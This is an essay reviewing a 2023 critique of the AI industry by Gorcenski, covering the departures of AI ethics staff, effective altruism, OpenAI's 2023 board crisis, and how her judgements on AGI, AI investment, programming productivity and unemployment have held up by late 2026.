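Timnit Gebru announced in December 2020 that Google had forced her out after a dispute over a paper on large language models. Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the paper fell below the company's standards and that she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday. Google cut off her email before she returned. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the paper covered the energy used in training, biased text in datasets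 too large to audit, misdirected research effort, and the ease of fooling people with fluent output. Google's search engine already depended on a large language model. Gorcenski's word "fired" reflects Gebru's account, though more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting against her treatment.

Gorcenski's claim that Microsoft dismissed its "Responsible AI team" is wrong as stated. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, and closed a separate ethics and society team that helped designers apply it. The ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere in Microsoft, and the company laid off the remaining seven or so in March 2023. The team had warned that Bing Image Creator could imitate living artists almost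 perfectly, and had suggested blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees said Microsoft ignored the suggestion, while the company said it had modified the tool in response to their concerns.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, broke up two teams. The first worked on "responsible innovation" and had about two dozen members, and Fortune (2022) reported that most would get other roles. Meta broke up the second, its responsible AI team, about a week before Gorcenski published her essay. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* notes that Meta had laid off some members earlier that year, but Verdict reported that most of those who remained went to work on generative AI. Neither breakup was a mass dismissal, although ethicists who report to a product team are probably less able to stop its products.

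All of this could have happened without any talk of extinction. Google's dispute with Gebru came two years before ChatGPT. At Microsoft, the executive in charge told the ethics team that the pressure from his superiors to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very very high". Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, which was enough of a motive by itself. Gorcenski is right that companies sideline people who might slow them down, but her examples don't show that extinction talk helped them do it.

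### Effective altruism as moral cover

Gorcenski calls effective altruism "packaged absolution" that gives the wealthy permission to take as much as they like. She compares it to the philanthropy of Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate who built libraries across America. Her modern example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and a prominent effective altruist. A jury convicted him of fraud three weeks before she published the essay, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

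The movement's philosophers had warned against what Bankman-Fried did. In 2017 William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it is almost always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the sake of the good you could do with it. Toby Ord warned in *The Precipice* (2020) that people who believe the stakes are immense can feel licensed to do whatever it takes, and told them never to give in to that temptation. Bankman-Fried apparently wasn't persuaded. Caroline Ellison, who ran FTX's sister company, testified that he called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by their consequences, and thought that utilitarian defences of rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" failed. Gorcenski has presented the reasoning of one very important follower as the movement's doctrine.

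She has better support for her account of longtermism, which she says makes present injustices "pale in comparison" with what we can do for future people. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote in a 2019 paper that, when evaluating actions, we can often start by ignoring their effects over the next hundred or even thousand years. Not all effective altruists think like this. Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to pledge a tenth of their income, originally to fight global poverty, and many in the movement still work mainly on such problems.

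Her claim that longtermism's biggest advocates were also the "most zealous evangelists of web3" fits Bankman-Fried but few others. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune by co-founding Facebook. Andreessen's firm raised $6.7 billion for crypto in 2021 and 2022, but he regards existential risk, longtermists' central worry, as an enemy idea.

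### Why OpenAI's board fired Altman

Within days of Altman's return to OpenAI after his dismissal, Gorcenski wrote that employees had "apparently raised concerns to the board" about superintelligent AI, and that he came back in a power grab that removed the two women who were trying to keep the company to its mission. The claim about employees' concerns probably comes from Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which cited two anonymous sources. ForkLog's *OpenAI board warned of a ‘breakthrough’ ahead of Sam Altman’s ouster* points out that even those sources called the researchers' letter one item in a long list of grievances.

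Later accounts are mostly about honesty. Helen Toner, one of the two women, said in 2024 that the directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). In video testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern that included resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition, he admitted taking several of its allegations from a single colleague without checking them, and he called the board's process rushed (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying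 to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Gorcenski's description of the two women is better supported. One of them, Tasha McCauley, testified that people were starting to doubt whether the nonprofit board controlled the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Both women lost their board seats. Altman also returned without a seat and didn't rejoin the board until March 2024.

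Toner, however, had once worked for Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation. Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be against its mission. He remembered Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Toner, the director most willing to give up a very valuable company for its charitable purpose, came from the movement that Gorcenski describes as an excuse for getting rich.

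## Have her judgements of the technology held up?

In November 2023 Gorcenski wrote that ChatGPT was "far from perfect" but "frighteningly good", and that generative AI might be the most important shift in technology since the World Wide Web. She was sceptical about what would come next, saying that AGI was not close, that the consultancy McKinsey had shown no common sense in valuing generative AI at up to $4.4 trillion a year, and that the bubble would burst. Three years later she looks wrong about the pace of progress, but her doubts about the money have held up better.

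### Mathematics and software

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and it passed. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

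A fixed set of questions gives a better idea of how fast the models have improved. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier to FrontierMath, its mathematics test. Professors and postdocs spent weeks on small research projects and turned each result into a problem with an answer that a computer could check. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), puts the best score at launch at about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

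The test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. It left the other 31 unchanged, and at launch the models had together solved only three problems, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

Epoch found the errors by having two AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. That is hard to reconcile with the view in Gorcenski's Thoughtworks article that LLMs can't reason about which code is good and which is bad. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs by themselves, now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

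Mathematics also shows how uneven the progress is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom had picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Each system worked without human guidance on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes and not its failures, so nobody knows the success rate. Two out of 68 is a low rate, though almost no human mathematician could match it.

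### Was AGI close?

Whether Gorcenski was right that AGI wasn't close depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No system does that yet. In the same month as Gorcenski's essay, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of several levels and put ChatGPT on the lowest, "emerging AGI". By their standard, a form of AGI already existed when she said it wasn't close.

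Test scores don't settle the matter, because they depend on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used its own standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, which is low enough that the model would need a lot of supervision in office work.

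"Close" is just as vague, but Gorcenski's argument narrows its meaning. Her charge that companies gave up nothing by promising not to build a superintelligence holds only if AGI was further off than companies and regulators plan for, which surely means at least ten years. If she meant only that nobody would have AGI in 2024, she was right, but a law passed that year would still have been in force when much stronger systems arrived.

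Gorcenski's judgement that AGI is "not close" has held up poorly if AGI means, as it loosely does in common use, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis and do a day's programming is much closer to that standard than anything available in 2023, even if it still fails at some office tasks. Models have since done things that she had no reason to expect, given the field's earlier failures.

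### McKinsey's trillions

In 2022 McKinsey estimated that the metaverse could generate $4 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030, compared with $200 billion to $300 billion in 2022. In June 2023, when the metaverse was already out of fashion, the firm estimated that generative AI could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. Gorcenski understandably found it remarkable that McKinsey made the second estimate "without a hint of irony".

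The AI figure was an estimate of potential value. McKinsey listed 63 business uses of generative AI and added up what they would be worth if companies throughout the economy adopted them. About three-quarters of the value came from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. The top of the range was about 4% of the roughly $105 trillion the world economy produced in 2023, which is huge but not ridiculous for a technology that Gorcenski herself compared to the web.

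Her argument is about McKinsey's reliability as a forecaster. Its record on the metaverse is a good reason to trust its next big estimate less, but that record can't show that generative AI is worth little. A more useful objection is that McKinsey estimated potential value, which leaves out most of what can go wrong. Companies have to pay for the computing, change their procedures and check the output, and competition may force them to pass much of the saving on to their customers. The estimate also had no deadline, so poor results in any given year could not prove it wrong.

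So far, many companies have saved less from AI than they hoped. *Why the AI economy is like a bad dating app* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain. Among those that had measured their savings, nearly 40% had cut costs by less than 10%, after aiming for 11% to 20%. One client of the business forecaster Amy Webb had started 14 or 15 AI pilots since the start of the year, and none had grown beyond a trial. Yet 90% of the companies in Bain's survey were increasing their AI budgets.

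### More code, but not much more software

Generative AI has advanced furthest in programming, so programming should show what happens when the technology works. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, by combining public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tool. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier and tracked how their output diverged. They used developers from a year earlier because many apparent non-users have AI tools that don't show up in the data.

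The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own and return the finished changes. Demirer and colleagues counted "commits", the sets of changes developers save to a project. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves.

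Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If σ is this elasticity and θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before, then even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the stage's output by at most

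(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With σ at 0.25 and θ at, say, 0.5, the limit is about 1.26, so unlimited code would increase output at the next stage by about 26% if the people there worked exactly as before. The limit disappears once AI can do the reviewing too, so the 30% figure applies only to the tools and working habits of the time.

Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. The researchers looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found more new apps from mid-2025 but no increase in use of new apps in their first three months. Either the additional apps are bad or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where a lot of the benefit could be. It also wasn't an experiment. Developers might take up an AI tool just as they start a busy project, although the researchers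 found no such jump in the same analysis of coding tools without AI.

Gorcenski's judgement has held up fairly well here. Demirer and colleagues found the bottleneck roughly where she had placed it in her Thoughtworks article, in the testing and review around the code. They didn't compare strong teams with weak ones, so her prediction that the best teams would gain most is still untested.

There is no obvious leap in national productivity figures either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, about the average annual growth since 1947. But AI would have to change many more kinds of work than programming to show up clearly in these figures. If programmers produced 2% of national output and each became 30% more productive, the total would rise by 0.6%, spread over however many years they took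 to adopt the tools.

### Does anybody want to talk to a chatbot?

Gorcenski wrote, "Nobody actually wants to interact with a chatbot over a human being." She was talking about the customer-service bots that companies installed before ChatGPT, and she was probably not far wrong about those. It would be unfair to read the line as a forecast that ChatGPT would flop, since she says a few paragraphs later that "suddenly, everyone was using AI, or at least playing around with it".

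More than a billion people now use AI, which rules out any comparison with the metaverse. We can't infer from this that they would choose a chatbot over a person, because the person is often unavailable or expensive. Someone who wants a contract explained at midnight, for example, can't choose a lawyer instead. In customer service the company usually makes the choice, so the spread of bots there reflects its costs more than callers' preferences. Still, "nobody" was too strong even in 2023, since plenty of people would rather not speak to a person about a parcel.

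### What would count as a burst?

Gorcenski wrote of "if—when—the GenAI bubble bursts" but didn't say when it would burst or what a burst would look like. Her forecast therefore can't quite be refuted, though events could confirm it.

A lot of money is at risk. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, going by figures in Fortune, after about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and on 4 December it was still about 12% below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November.

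These losses are painful, but the Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, when the dotcom bubble burst, and took until 2015 to recover. In a comparable AI crash, companies would abandon planned data centres, AI developers would fail because nobody would lend to them, and share prices would stay down for years. None of that had happened by early December 2026. Webb told Lichtenberg that she expects a reckoning as early as 2027, once investors ask what the pilot projects have achieved, though she doesn't think it will resemble "a normal dotcom bubble and burst".

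If the AI bubble does burst, it won't settle as much as Gorcenski hopes. She wanted a burst to help people "immunize" themselves against the next craze. But investors can pay far too much for something useful. Her own essay describes the dotcom crash and how the web became an essential part of daily life within a few years. A crash in AI shares would show that people had overpaid, but it wouldn't make the models less capable.

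### Unemployment without AGI

Gorcenski lists mass unemployment first among the "real concerns about AI safety", which is hard to reconcile with her other views. To put millions of people out of work, AI would have to be able to do enough of their work that employers stop needing them. If AI is overvalued and nowhere near human ability, it's not obvious how it could do this.

She could answer this objection in two ways. First, managers may replace people with systems that do the job worse but are cheap. She says much the same about the early chatbots, which she thought companies wanted so that they could "decimate their customer service teams". People can certainly lose their jobs this way, but employers who got rid of workers they needed would lose customers or have to hire again, so it's a poor explanation for lasting mass unemployment. Second, many narrow systems could each take over one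 kind of job, without any general intelligence. That is consistent, and it is probably the best version of her view. But the more jobs such systems can do between them, the closer they get to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. Gorcenski can worry about translators and call-centre staff while denying that AGI is near, but it's much harder to be sure that AGI isn't near while expecting mass unemployment soon.

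AI has not caused mass unemployment yet. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and Lichtenberg cites an analysis by Oxford Economics that put such layoffs at 4.5% of all US job losses. Even these figures may overstate AI's effect. Marc Andreessen, who has every reason to defend AI, said in March 2026 that big companies were using it as a "silver bullet excuse" for laying off people they had hired during the pandemic.

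Counting layoffs can also miss a shortfall in jobs. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that global call-centre employment had fallen 5.3% from its peak in December 2023, which fits Gorcenski's remark about customer service. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. They name AI only as a possible cause, and attribute the gap to companies not hiring people in the first place.
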